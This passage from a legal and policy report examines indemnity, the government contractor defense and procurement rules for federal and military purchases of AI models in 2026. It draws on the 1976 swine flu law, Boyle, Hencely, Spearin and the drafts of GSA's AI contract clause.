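| Developer | $300 million | $5 million |
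| Government | $0 | $295 million |

The figures in the right-hand column apply only if the contract's definition of the risk includes driving errors by the model. If it mentions only hazardous cargo, the developer would again pay $300 million. If the developer had cut its insurance coverage to $50 million after approval, the government would still owe $295 million and the developer would owe $55 million. If the product were instead a threat detector with SAFETY Act protection and the deaths came from a terrorist attack, a $100 million liability cap would leave the injured people and their families without the other $300 million.

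### The swine flu vaccine

In 1976 Congress used indemnity to end vaccine makers' refusal to supply a swine flu vaccine. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, President Gerald Ford announced a program to vaccinate the whole country, and the government asked for 200 million doses. The vaccine makers were already nervous about lawsuits because in 1974 an appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against one of them, Wyeth, for an infant who caught polio after a vaccination. Experts had testified that the vaccine was not the cause.

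*Liability*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's 1978 history of the program, describes what followed. Government lawyers first tried to solve the problem by contract. The government could take over the duty to warn patients, but the Anti-Deficiency Act stopped it from promising to cover the companies' legal costs. On May 24 Merrell, the smallest of the four manufacturers but the intended source of a quarter of the vaccine, broke off the talks and demanded indemnity for everything except its own negligence. A month later an insurance trade association told officials that no insurer would cover the manufacturers after June 30. The companies held the vaccine in bulk, unbottled, until Congress acted.

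*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* describes the government as giving in quickly to an ultimatum. Neustadt and Fineberg's chronology suggests it gave in more slowly, since the contract talks had lasted six weeks and Congress received the first indemnity bill coolly. *Public Law 94-380*, which became law on August 12, 1976, went further than a contract clause could because it made the United States the defendant. People who blamed the vaccine for an injury had to file claims against the government, which could then recover its costs from a manufacturer that had been negligent or broken its contract.

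The manufacturers supplied the vaccine, and about 45 million people received it. The government halted the program in December after cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease. According to GAO, the Public Health Service had recorded only 27 other vaccine claims since 1963. By October 1980, the swine flu program had produced 3,965 claims and 1,384 lawsuits. The government had denied 2,666 of the claims and paid about $13.2 million in all, with 1,157 lawsuits still pending. GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* put the total amount claimed at about $3.16 billion by December 1978, compared with the $230 million in liability insurance that the manufacturers had eventually obtained. The insurers had worried less about losing cases than about the cost of defending many weak ones, and the number of denials suggests that this concern was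 reasonable.

The manufacturers' objection was about money. They did not argue that the vaccine was dangerous, and they accepted responsibility for their own negligence. Once someone else agreed to be sued, they had no further objection. One insurance company president told Neustadt and Fineberg that if the public was really in danger, the government should take the risk because it could afford to.

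The precedent applies to an AI developer only if the developer would agree to the use once it knew it would never have to pay a claim. The vaccine makers sold the vaccine once the 1976 law protected them from claims. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because of Claude's errors. A similar law would not have resolved that objection, because indemnification doesn't prevent errors, just as the 1976 law didn't prevent any cases of Guillain-Barré.

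Companies' motives are often mixed, and a developer could describe a fear of lawsuits as a safety concern. An offer of indemnity would help reveal this. If the developer dropped its objection as soon as the Department agreed to cover the liability, the objection was probably financial. This test is less reliable when the Department is also threatening the company, because the developer might give in while still doubting that the use is safe.

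The 1976 law also let injured people claim directly from the government, which was able to pay. Under a Public Law 85-804 clause, they would first have to win against the developer. A developer whose main worry was that victims would go uncompensated might reasonably accept terms like those of 1976.

### Costs that stay with the developer

An indemnity cannot undo an injury, and the standard clause also leaves several harms to the developer uncovered. It covers civil claims, so it would not pay a criminal fine or keep an executive out of prison. Its wording does not exclude foreign judgments, and the government might reimburse one, but the clause could not stop a foreign court from hearing a case or a foreign prosecutor from questioning employees who travel there. It also does not compensate a company if customers leave or researchers resign over a mistaken strike.

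The clause is especially ill-suited to surveillance. It covers death, personal injury and property damage, and it is unclear whether "personal injury" includes an invasion of privacy. If it doesn't, the standard terms would not protect a developer sued for helping to compile files on Americans, and the agency would have to find other authority to indemnify the developer.

### Indemnity in the 2026 agreements

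No public record shows that any 2026 military AI agreement includes an indemnity, or that the Department offered one. The fullest account of the contracts is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages of agreements and amendments that the site obtained by suing the government. Neither that article nor its companion, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), reports an indemnity term.

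This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because the government blacked out large parts of the documents, including a whole section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 27 amendment. When the articles appeared in September, the government had released only OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, not its competitors' agreements.

### Selling against one's own safety determination

Suppose a developer's chief executive signs a memo concluding that the model is too unreliable to choose targets, and the company then sells it for that purpose because the Department has promised an indemnity. Could the Department later refuse to pay by claiming that the company acted in bad faith?

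The clause does not define "willful misconduct" or "lack of good faith". The government's lawyers could argue that knowingly supplying an unfit product meets any sensible definition. The developer's better argument is that the clause exists for work that both sides know to be dangerous. If the developer gave the Department its memo, and the Department agreed to a definition of the risk that included targeting errors, it is hard to see how the developer deceived anyone.

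The danger is much greater if the developer doesn't disclose the memo. A developer that asks for indemnity while its leaders conceal their conclusion about the product gives the government a strong case for bad faith. Developers with Pentagon agreements may find it hard to claim that the government never asked about risks, because the July 2025 agreements, according to The Intercept, scheduled "risk forecasting" exercises in which the companies would help the Department understand the risks of upcoming models.

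If the developer in the truck example were found to have acted in bad faith, the government could refuse to cover its own claim for the wrecked truck, but the exclusion would not affect the $295 million it owed toward the judgment for the bus passengers. Two other risks are more serious. The agency head could cite the memo when deciding whether payment was "just and reasonable". The developer's insurer might also refuse to pay, since liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected. The developer would then argue that the government must pay the uninsured amount as a loss that insurance did not compensate, and the government would reply that its share cannot increase because insurance covered less. The text of the clause supports both readings.

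Terms like those of 1976 would be harsher for the developer because they would let the government recover from a negligent supplier. The developer's written warning could then become the main evidence against it. The developer should insist that the contract record the warning and state that the government knowingly accepted the risk.

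## When a developer can be sued over a government use

An indemnity is worth little to a developer that nobody could successfully sue. Under federal case law, the government contractor defense protects a company from some suits by people hurt in government operations if the company did what the government ordered or approved. Two Supreme Court decisions in 2026 limited how far companies can rely on such protection, and the defense's conditions fit a general-purpose AI model badly.

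### Why injured people sue the company

Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. Congress gave that consent for many injuries in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, with several exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Are State Tort Claims Against Military Contractors Preempted?* (2025) describes two that matter here. The government remains immune from claims that arise from fighting in wartime (the combatant activities exception) and from claims over decisions that call for official judgment (the discretionary function exception). The Supreme Court also held in 1950 that soldiers can't sue the government over injuries from their service.

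The Act's definition of a federal agency excludes contractors, so these exceptions don't directly protect them. A person hurt by military equipment may therefore be able to sue only the company that supplied it, usually under a state's ordinary injury law.

### Doing what the government ordered

In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled for a company that had built dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government to improve navigation. The company also used the paddle wheels of its steamboats to speed up the current, and about 95 acres of a nearby property washed away. The owners sued the company and lost because Congress had the power to authorize the work and the company had done only what the government told it to do. The owners had to seek any compensation for the land from the government.

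A contractor loses this protection if it goes beyond its instructions, or if the government had no legal power to give them. The second condition is especially important for surveillance. If an agency hires a developer to run its model over Americans' private messages, and a court later finds that the agency needed a warrant, *Yearsley* would not protect the developer. A developer that accepts an "any lawful use" clause and does such work on its own servers takes the risk that government lawyers have misread the law. The risk is smaller when the agency runs the model itself, as the Department did with Claude, because the developer's staff are not reading the messages.

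In February 2026 the Supreme Court decided how early a contractor can use *Yearsley* to get out of a lawsuit. GEO Group runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado. Detainees alleged that GEO made them clean the common areas without pay, on threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO replied that the government had authorized both policies. The trial judge found that GEO had devised the policies itself. GEO tried to appeal immediately, arguing that it shared the government's immunity and so had a right not to stand trial.

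All nine justices ruled against GEO, and the federal government had sided with the detainees on this point. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* gives a contractor an ordinary defense, a way to show that it acted lawfully. A contractor whose defense fails before trial must therefore go through the trial before it can appeal. In *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1*, Walsh, Sacilotto and colleagues (2026) expect more people to sue as a result and to have more leverage in settlement talks. They note that a trial judge can still allow an early appeal but rarely does.

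A developer with a good defense could thus spend years producing documents and witnesses before any court accepted the defense. So an indemnity that covers legal costs, as the standard clause under Public Law 85-804 does, has some value even to a developer that would eventually win.

### The helicopter hatch

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court extended protection to companies that build equipment to a government-approved design. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach during a training exercise on April 27, 1983, but drowned because he couldn't get out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Liability Issue*, three crewmen escaped through open windows at the back, but the window beside Boyle opened only outward, against the water pressure.

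Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, the Sikorsky division of United Technologies, and a jury awarded $725,000. An appeals court overturned the award. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court agreed that federal law can block this kind of suit, but it sent the case back to make sure the appeals court had not weighed evidence that the jury should have weighed.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, saw a conflict between Virginia law, which on the father's theory required a safer hatch, and the contract, which required the hatch in the approved plans. He reasoned that if companies had to pay damages over designs the government had chosen, they would refuse to build them or raise their prices, and the public would bear the cost. Military design also involves trade-offs, including between "greater safety and greater combat effectiveness", and Congress had already protected the government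 from suits over that kind of judgment.

The Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the United States did not.

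The first two conditions ensure that a government officer, and not only the company, considered the feature that caused the harm. The third removes an incentive for manufacturers to hide dangers. Without it, a manufacturer that hid a danger would still be protected from suits, and reporting the danger might lose it the contract.

Boyle's father had proposed a stricter rule. It would have required a company with more than a minimal part in the design to warn of the design's risks, point out any safer alternatives it could reasonably know of, and get the government's clear instruction to go ahead anyway. Scalia rejected this because it would discourage companies from helping with design and would leave them open to liability unless they found every defect. The rule the Court adopted requires a supplier to report the dangers it knows about, but not to search for others.

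Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" by an official who never noticed the defect. A company could then escape liability for an obvious flaw simply because it had missed the flaw too. This objection is even stronger for AI, because no procurement officer can tell from a model's weights what it will mistake for a tank, whereas a competent engineer can see from a drawing which way a hatch opens.

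### The bombing at Bagram

The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) concerned a contractor accused of disobeying the military. On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, set off a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, had stopped Nayeb to question him before he reached a larger crowd, and the blast left Hencely with a fractured skull and brain injuries. Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, which ran support services there. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans, and had cleared Nayeb despite knowing of his past with the Taliban.

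The Army's investigators nonetheless put most of the blame on Fluor. They found that its supervisors had let Nayeb borrow tools he didn't need for his job, which he used to build the bomb, and had failed to escort him off the base after his shift. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the case under a rule that barred such suits whenever a contractor worked under military command in combat operations, even if the contractor had ignored its instructions.

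On April 22, 2026, six justices revived the suit. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* applies when the government "has directed a contractor to do the very thing" at issue. The military had neither ordered nor authorized the lax supervision Hencely alleged, so Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law. Thomas relied on an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer must still include a safety feature that state law requires, because nothing in the order prevents it.

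Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. Alito argued that the Constitution gives only the federal government the power to wage war, so states can't use injury suits to regulate security on a base in a war zone. Fluor planned to blame the military at trial, so a jury would have to judge the decision to let a former Taliban member onto the base. Lawyers could demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath, and the court might have to apply Afghan law. Fluor might also have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army was partly at fault, because Hencely couldn't sue the Army.

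The majority replied that American courts had heard suits over wartime conduct since the early republic. In 1804, for instance, the Court held a navy captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship on orders that went beyond what Congress had allowed. Thomas added that Congress can protect contractors when it wants to, as it did for companies that carried out atomic weapons tests.

Alito's concern about evidence applies strongly to AI. A trial over a mistaken strike might require the list of targets, the commander's reasons and the data given to the model, much of it classified. According to *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*, a client alert from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the ruling left two other defenses in place. One lets courts decline questions that belong to the political branches, and the other lets the government withhold state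 secrets. Either might end a suit over a classified operation before a jury heard it.

The firm also argues that Thomas narrowed *Boyle*, which had protected companies when the government merely approved a design. This criticism has some force because Thomas's summary of the first condition drops the word "reasonably" before "precise", although he didn't announce a change. The difference matters to AI developers because the government may approve a model's behavior but rarely dictates how a developer trains it.

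Congress can change the rule, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists several options. Congress could do nothing and let the courts work out the details. It could block suits over combat activities, generally or in defined situations, and extend that protection even to contractors that broke their contracts. A narrower law would protect only companies that followed specific commands. Congress could also make clear that the combat exception does not protect contractors.

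A developer that fears lawsuits would be better off with a statute barring them than with an indemnity, because the statute would remove most of the cost of defending against them. But the statute would also leave injured people with nobody to sue, unless Congress let them claim compensation from the government, as it did for the swine flu vaccine.

### A model the government did not design

Buying a finished product generally does not count as approving precise specifications. Scalia gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number and happens to get hatches that open outward. The government has no real interest in that feature, so a suit over it would not interfere with any federal decision. Thomas repeated the point in *Hencely*. An agency that licenses a commercial AI model is in much the same position as that officer. Agencies most often buy AI this way, so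 the government contractor defense is weakest for the most common kind of purchase.

A developer has a stronger defense when the government asks for changes. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI that would rarely refuse. If such a model carried out a dangerous instruction that the ordinary version would have declined, the developer could argue that the government had chosen this feature, as it chose the hatch. The argument would not help if the model mistook an ambulance for a missile launcher, because the government did not request that behavior.

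Accuracy targets are harder to classify. A contract might require a model to identify 95 percent of vehicles correctly. Like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, this target sets a result and leaves the method to the developer. The developer could answer that an official who accepts 95 percent has also accepted five errors in every hundred, and that a suit over one of those errors second-guesses the official's decision. This argument seems fair if the record shows that officials compared the error rate with the alternatives, but it is much weaker if someone copied the figure from a sales brochure.

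The second condition, that the product match the specifications, is also hard to apply. An inspector can compare a hatch with its drawing, but a model can give different answers to the same question, and the developer may replace it with a new version every few months. A developer that updates a model without asking may be supplying something the government never approved. To keep its defense, it would need to keep supplying the approved version or get each update approved.

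Developers are better placed to meet the third condition, because many already publish system cards, documents that report a model's test results and known weaknesses. According to Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards*, these cards serve mainly as evidence in court, and one might show that a company should have known that a model was wrong for its product. A developer could likewise use a card to show that the government knew of a danger. But a card that reports general test scores may not mention the fault that matters in a particular military job, so a developer that knows of one should report it directly to the government.

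### One accident, three versions

Suppose the Army uses an AI model to fly cargo drones between two bases in Arizona and to choose emergency landing sites. The developer's tests show that at dusk the model mistakes an occupied sports field for empty ground in 1 landing out of 50. One evening a drone loses power and comes down on a football practice, and a coach loses a leg. The coach sues the developer.

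In the first scenario, the developer had sent the Army these test results and advised against flying at dusk. The contracting officer replied in writing that the flights would go ahead, and approved specifications that named the model version, the hours of operation and automatic landings with no human check. The model then performed as the tests had predicted. The coach's lawyers would argue that the Army never specified how the model should recognize a field, so the case resembles that of the air conditioner. The developer would answer that an officer had considered this exact danger and accepted it, and would probably win. But a judge who read *Hencely* strictly might decide that the Army had approved the flights without approving the flaw.

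If the Army had approved the same specifications but the developer had left the test results in an internal memo, the defense would fail because the developer knew of a danger and didn't report it. The exception is if the Army already knew of the danger from its own testing. The coach's lawyers could also use the memo as evidence of negligence. If the developer had never tested the model at dusk, it could meet the warning condition because it would have had no known danger to report. But it would have less evidence that any officer had weighed the risk, and the coach could argue that a careful company would have run the test.

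In the last version, the developer gave the warning, and the Army responded by requiring one of the developer's employees to approve every landing. That evening the developer had nobody in that role. Its warning no longer helps, because it didn't provide what the Army had approved. *Yearsley* doesn't apply either, because the developer departed from its instructions. Nor could the developer defend itself by showing that the accident happened in a war zone, since Fluor made a similar argument in *Hencely* and lost.

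Even if the developer lost the defense, the coach would still have to prove under Arizona law that the model was defective or the developer was careless, and that this caused the injury.

### What a warning achieves

A written safety determination can serve as the warning that *Boyle* requires. To be useful in court, it should identify the danger and reach the government before the harm occurs. Amodei's emails to the Department about Claude's limits would help Anthropic show it had warned of unreliability in general. A letter stating how often, and in what conditions, the model confused two kinds of vehicle would be much stronger evidence. A developer that sells through a prime contractor should make sure the warning reaches the government, because the condition refers to what the supplier told the United States.

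The defense therefore protects a developer that discloses its concerns and supplies the model anyway, but it gives no right to refuse. In *Boyle*, Scalia assumed that a contractor could decline to build a design, but he treated refusal as a harm to the government that the defense would help prevent. Miller & Chevalier advise contractors that they might respond to *Hencely* by "simply refusing to perform activities" they consider too risky. That advice relies on a company's ordinary freedom to turn down work, which the defense does not protect.

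The more carefully a developer documents its objection to a use, the more likely it is that a person injured by that use goes uncompensated. A developer that objected because people would get hurt may find this perverse. In the version of the drone accident where the developer warned the Army, the coach would probably recover nothing from the developer. The coach might get nothing from the Army either, because the decision to fly at dusk could count as a discretionary function. Terms like those of the 1976 vaccine law would give the coach someone to claim from.

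### Open questions

None of the four Supreme Court cases involved software, and several questions about AI remain unsettled, including whether *Boyle* covers civilian agencies. According to Walsh and colleagues, three federal appeals courts have applied it to civilian contracts, while the Ninth Circuit has generally limited it to military equipment. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. A developer sued there over a model it sold to an immigration agency might not be able to use the defense.

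It is also unclear whether a hosted model is equipment or a service. *Boyle* concerned the purchase of equipment, and the Defense Department told contractors in 2008 that the decision did not protect them when they supplied services. A developer that runs the model on its own servers, monitors its use and sends staff to help looks more like a service provider than a developer that delivers a fixed copy does.

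Walsh and colleagues note that it is also unsettled whether contractors can claim qualified immunity. This doctrine protects officials from some suits over constitutional rights and, unlike *Yearsley*, allows an immediate appeal. The answer would matter most to a developer accused of helping with unlawful surveillance.

Mistaken strikes in wartime may be the hardest case. Before *Hencely*, five federal appeals courts had held that the combatant activities exception could block suits against contractors in some circumstances, but they used different tests. The ruling displaced the broadest test, which required only that the contractor work under military command as part of combat operations. Now much depends on whether a court attributes the harm to the military's own decision. Relatives of a family killed in a strike would blame the developer for training a model that misread the images,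 while the developer would blame the officer who relied on the model. If the weapon chose the target without any officer reviewing it, the developer would have to argue that the military's decision to deploy the weapon covered every target it later picked.

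## Who judges fitness under procurement rules

Procurement rules settle in advance who judges whether a product is fit for use, and at most stages that is the agency. In an injury suit, by contrast, a court determines afterward who approved the product. A developer has the most freedom before it signs a contract, when it can decline to sell without giving a reason. It has the least during performance, when the usual rules require it to keep working even if it thinks the agency is wrong.

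Suppose the Air Force buys a commercial AI model to summarize aircraft repair logs. A year later, commanders also want the model to decide which aircraft are safe to fly. The developer's tests show that the model misses 1 in 40 serious faults, so the developer judges it unfit for that job.

### Before signing

The agency decides what it needs and describes those needs in a solicitation. A company that objects to a term can file a bid protest with GAO or the Court of Federal Claims, arguing that the term restricts competition more than the agency's needs justify. Such a protest is hard to win on a military question, because GAO gives agencies wide discretion over their own needs, and more discretion when lives or national defense are at stake. Bidding on different terms seldom works either, since agencies normally reject a bid that takes exception to an important requirement.

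No procurement rule requires a company to bid. A developer that thinks its model is unfit for flight decisions can turn down a contract for that use without proving the model unfit.

A developer can lose this freedom earlier than it expects. Many federal contracts run for a base year followed by several option years. The agency alone decides whether to use the options, and if it does, the company must perform. A developer that signs a one-year deal with four one-year options may have given up its right to walk away for five years.

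### The seller's license

When an agency buys commercial software, it normally accepts the seller's public license, including its usage policy, to the extent that the license fits federal law and the agency's needs. If the Air Force accepts a license whose usage policy rules out safety decisions about aircraft, it has promised not to use the model for them.

Software companies often require business customers to indemnify them against claims that arise from the customer's use. The Anti-Deficiency Act bars agencies from making such an open-ended promise, so the standard federal terms for commercial purchases make it unenforceable against the government. A developer selling to the Air Force therefore loses a protection that it may get from an airline, and an official's offer to bear the liability would restore some of that protection.

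The standard terms also rank the parts of a contract in case they conflict. The license ranks above the general paragraph on warranties but below the one on disputes. A seller's disclaimer of warranties can therefore take effect, but a term that lets the seller cut off a customer during a dispute probably can't. GSA made this explicit for its own commercial contracts in 2018, requiring a supplier that believes an agency has broken the license to pursue a legal claim and keep performing in the meantime.

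The wording varies from contract to contract, partly because agencies have been replacing the text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation since 2025 through class deviations, which are agency-wide departures from the published rules. The Department of Commerce (2025), for example, replaced a long series of class deviations with a single one covering every revised part, effective January 15, 2026. A developer has to read the clauses in its own contract, because an older summary may describe a different version.

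### Warranties and the Spearin rule

A sale can include promises about fitness that nobody negotiated. One, called merchantability, is that the product suits the ordinary purposes of such goods. Another is that it suits the buyer's particular purpose. Under general American sales law, this promise arises when the seller has reason to know the purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's skill in choosing the product. The standard federal terms for commercial purchases include both promises and define the particular purpose as the one described in the contract.

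In the Air Force example, the developer would be promising that the model can summarize repair logs, not that it can clear an aircraft for takeoff. An "any lawful use" clause makes this less certain, because a government lawyer might argue that the contract described every lawful use as its purpose. The better reading is that the clause grants permission without describing a purpose, but a careful developer would have the contract state that.

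A written safety determination also helps protect the developer. If the developer tells the Air Force before the sale that the model misses 1 serious fault in 40, the Air Force can hardly claim to have relied on the developer's judgment that the model was fit for flight decisions. The warning moves both the judgment and most of the contractual risk to the customer, but it doesn't stop the customer from going ahead.

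When the government dictates the design, the responsibility falls on the government instead. In 1905 George Spearin agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. The Navy's plans required him to move a section of sewer that crossed the site, and specified its dimensions, materials and location. He built the sewer as instructed. About a year later, heavy rain and a high tide burst it and flooded the excavation. The plans hadn't shown a dam in a connecting sewer, which had helped to build up the pressure.

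Spearin refused to resume work unless the Navy accepted responsibility for the damage and either removed the danger or agreed to take responsibility for future floods. The Navy canceled his contract. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the Supreme Court ruled for Spearin. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a contractor who must build to the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them. The Court also held that Spearin was justified in refusing to continue.

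United States v. Spearin is one of the few cases in which the Supreme Court approved a contractor's refusal to continue work it considered dangerous, but it gives limited support to an AI developer. Spearin demanded that the Navy either fix the sewers or carry the risk. A government offer to bear the liability would have met his demand, but it would not resolve the objection of a developer who refuses because people could die.

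The rule also covers only designs that the government dictates. If the Air Force writes the model's instructions and sets the threshold at which it reports a fault, the Air Force is responsible for any bad result those choices cause. If the contract only requires the model to catch 39 faults in 40, the developer chooses the method and bears the risk of falling short. A company also can't bid on a design it knows to be defective without disclosing the defect and later rely on the rule. And as Hercules learned, the rule doesn't require the government to reimburse a contractor for settlements with injured outsiders.

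### Delivery

The agency also judges whether the delivered product meets the contract. It may inspect or test the product, and can make the seller fix or replace whatever falls short. The seller can't insist on more thorough tests. Under the standard commercial terms, the government can still act on a defect after accepting the product, but only within a reasonable time after it found the defect or should have found it.

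Acceptance means the product matches the contract. If the Air Force tests a model on 500 repair logs and approves the summaries, nobody has judged whether the model can clear aircraft for flight. When an agency puts software it already holds to a new use, there is no new delivery, so the procurement rules provide no second inspection. Weapons are partly an exception because Directive 3000.09 calls for a separate determination that a system will work with appropriate care, but the directive is a weapons policy, not a purchasing rule.

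### During performance

Whether the Air Force can require the developer to do new work depends on the contract's changes clause. In many contracts for custom products or services, the contracting officer can order changes within the contract's general scope without the company's consent. The company must carry them out, but can claim more money or time. The standard commercial terms allow changes only by written agreement, so under them the Air Force could not order the developer to adapt the model for flight decisions.

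Even the stronger clause doesn't let the government order a cardinal change, which is one so drastic that the company would have to do materially different work from what it agreed to do. Courts treat such an order as a breach of contract by the government. In 1971, for example, the Court of Claims applied this rule to a builder who had to rebuild a hangar that collapsed, allegedly because of the government's faulty design. Turning a tool that summarizes paperwork into one that decides whether a pilot takes off may well be a cardinal change.

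A developer that stops work on this ground takes a risk, because it learns whether it was right only when a court or appeals board rules. If the judges decide the change was ordinary, the developer was in default and may owe the government the extra cost of hiring a replacement.

Both protections assume that the agency needs something new from the developer. If the Air Force runs the model on its own computers, it can start asking the model about airworthiness. That would breach a license limited to repair summaries. Under an "any lawful use" clause, however, the developer agreed to this use when it signed, so it cannot contest the use as a change, cardinal or otherwise. The clause can therefore take away the developer's protection against changes as well as its usage policy.

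If the license forbids the new use but the Air Force reads it differently, the developer must first submit a claim to the contracting officer, who works for the Air Force. The officer's decision is final unless the company appeals in time, and the company normally has to keep working until the dispute ends. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, traces this duty to keep working to a federal statute that lets agencies require it by contract, and to a standard disputes clause under which the contractor must "proceed diligently with performance". Trope notes that commercial contracts seldom impose such a duty.

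The standard disputes clause covers claims "arising under the contract". A government breach as serious as a cardinal change arguably falls outside that phrase, so the company may be able to stop work. The Defense Department has long used a stricter version for aircraft, missiles, warships, combat vehicles and their related electronics. Under that version, the company must also keep working during disputes that merely relate to the contract, so a developer whose model is part of one of those systems has even less room to stop.

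A company that stops anyway also risks a bad performance rating. Contracting officers write a report on each contractor at least once a year, and other officials consult it when they award new work. Trope thinks these rules help explain why Google kept working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to label objects in drone footage, after thousands of employees asked it to cancel. He thinks Google probably had no right to cancel. Google waited for the contract to end and declined to seek follow-on contracts.

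The government can leave much more easily. Under a termination for convenience clause, it can end a contract at any time without alleging fault. It pays for work already done and reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the company expected from the remaining work. Contractors have no matching right. If Anthropic had supplied Claude under an ordinary federal contract, the Department could have ended the arrangement on the day talks failed, while Anthropic could have left early only with the Department's agreement.

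### The Pentagon's order of January 9

In 2026 the government tried twice to set the terms of government use in advance. The first attempt was a strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. In it, Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. The memo also requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

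An agency accepts a seller's usual license only to the extent that it meets the agency's needs. With this wording, Hegseth had in effect declared that a license with a military usage policy never does. A contracting officer buying low-risk software, such as a tool that sorts invoices, would have to ask for the same rights as one buying software for battle planning.

The memo is an order to the Department's own staff. It can't change a contract a company has already signed, and under the standard commercial terms both sides would have to agree to the new clause. It mainly affects new purchases, where a company must accept the clause or lose the sale.

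In his memo, Hegseth tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model does what people intend). He directs the Department to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and to make deployment that fast a primary criterion in choosing models. A new board can waive requirements that no statute imposes, and the memo lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles.

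These instructions weaken the Department's claim to be the better judge. That claim depends on comparing a model with the people who now do the work, and a 30-day schedule leaves little time for the comparison, particularly when the developer releases another model a few months later. Hegseth could reply that soldiers learn more from using a tool than from a long certification process, and that delay also leads to deaths. That argument is reasonable for repair summaries, where someone can catch a mistake, but weak for a model that clears aircraft for flight.

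### GSA's AI clause

GSA's attempt covered civilian purchasing. On March 6, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, it published a draft AI clause for its Schedule contracts, the pre-negotiated agreements through which agencies buy commercial products. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing to "produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or model supplier's discretionary policies. GSA defined outputs to include actions, so the ban on refusals would have covered AI agents as well as chatbots.

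Under the next sentence of the draft, the ban did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would apparently have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked requests on policy grounds, but could have left the model's trained refusals alone. It is unclear whether the developer could have kept a refusal it had trained into the model to carry out its policy. The draft also did not define "discretionary". If a developer blocked flight decisions because the model misses 1 fault in 40, the developer would call the block a technical limit, while the agency could call it a policy choice.

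The draft would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms by placing the clause in the part of the contract that ranks highest when terms conflict, well above the seller's license. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that the clause would take precedence even over a seller's terms of sale and service. Contractors would have been responsible for the compliance of model developers that had no contract with the government. The draft included one exception, which let an agency and a contractor jointly revise the license for a particular order.

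Companies objected quickly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (2026) warned of less competition and higher costs to the government. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), by Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins of the law firm Jenner & Block, lists the other main complaints: the clause's breadth, its ban on foreign components, the unlimited license, and GSA's use of an informal process to make a major rule. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and took the clause out of its next contract update.

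GSA published a new draft on June 17 that dropped the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals. According to Pullin and colleagues, the license now covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed for them. This is close to what a developer would want. In the example, a license to summarize repair logs would no longer cover flight decisions. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license but still wanted a clearer scope and lighter duties for smaller companies.

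The June draft was stricter about the "unbiased AI principles", requirements for truthful and politically neutral answers that come from a 2025 executive order. It required contractors to ensure that the model met them, whereas the March version had required only commercial efforts to do so. Pullin and colleagues warned that this could cause problems for models with built-in safety policies, and advised contractors to keep records of government requests that a model refused. An agency could have treated some safety refusals as bias even without a ban on refusals.

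*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still objecting. GSA then softened the provision again. The final text requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity and admit uncertainty. Tillipman, quoted in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), saw the changes as a sign of "how unworkable" the original requirement had been. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also preferred the final version, but thought an official could still use it "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

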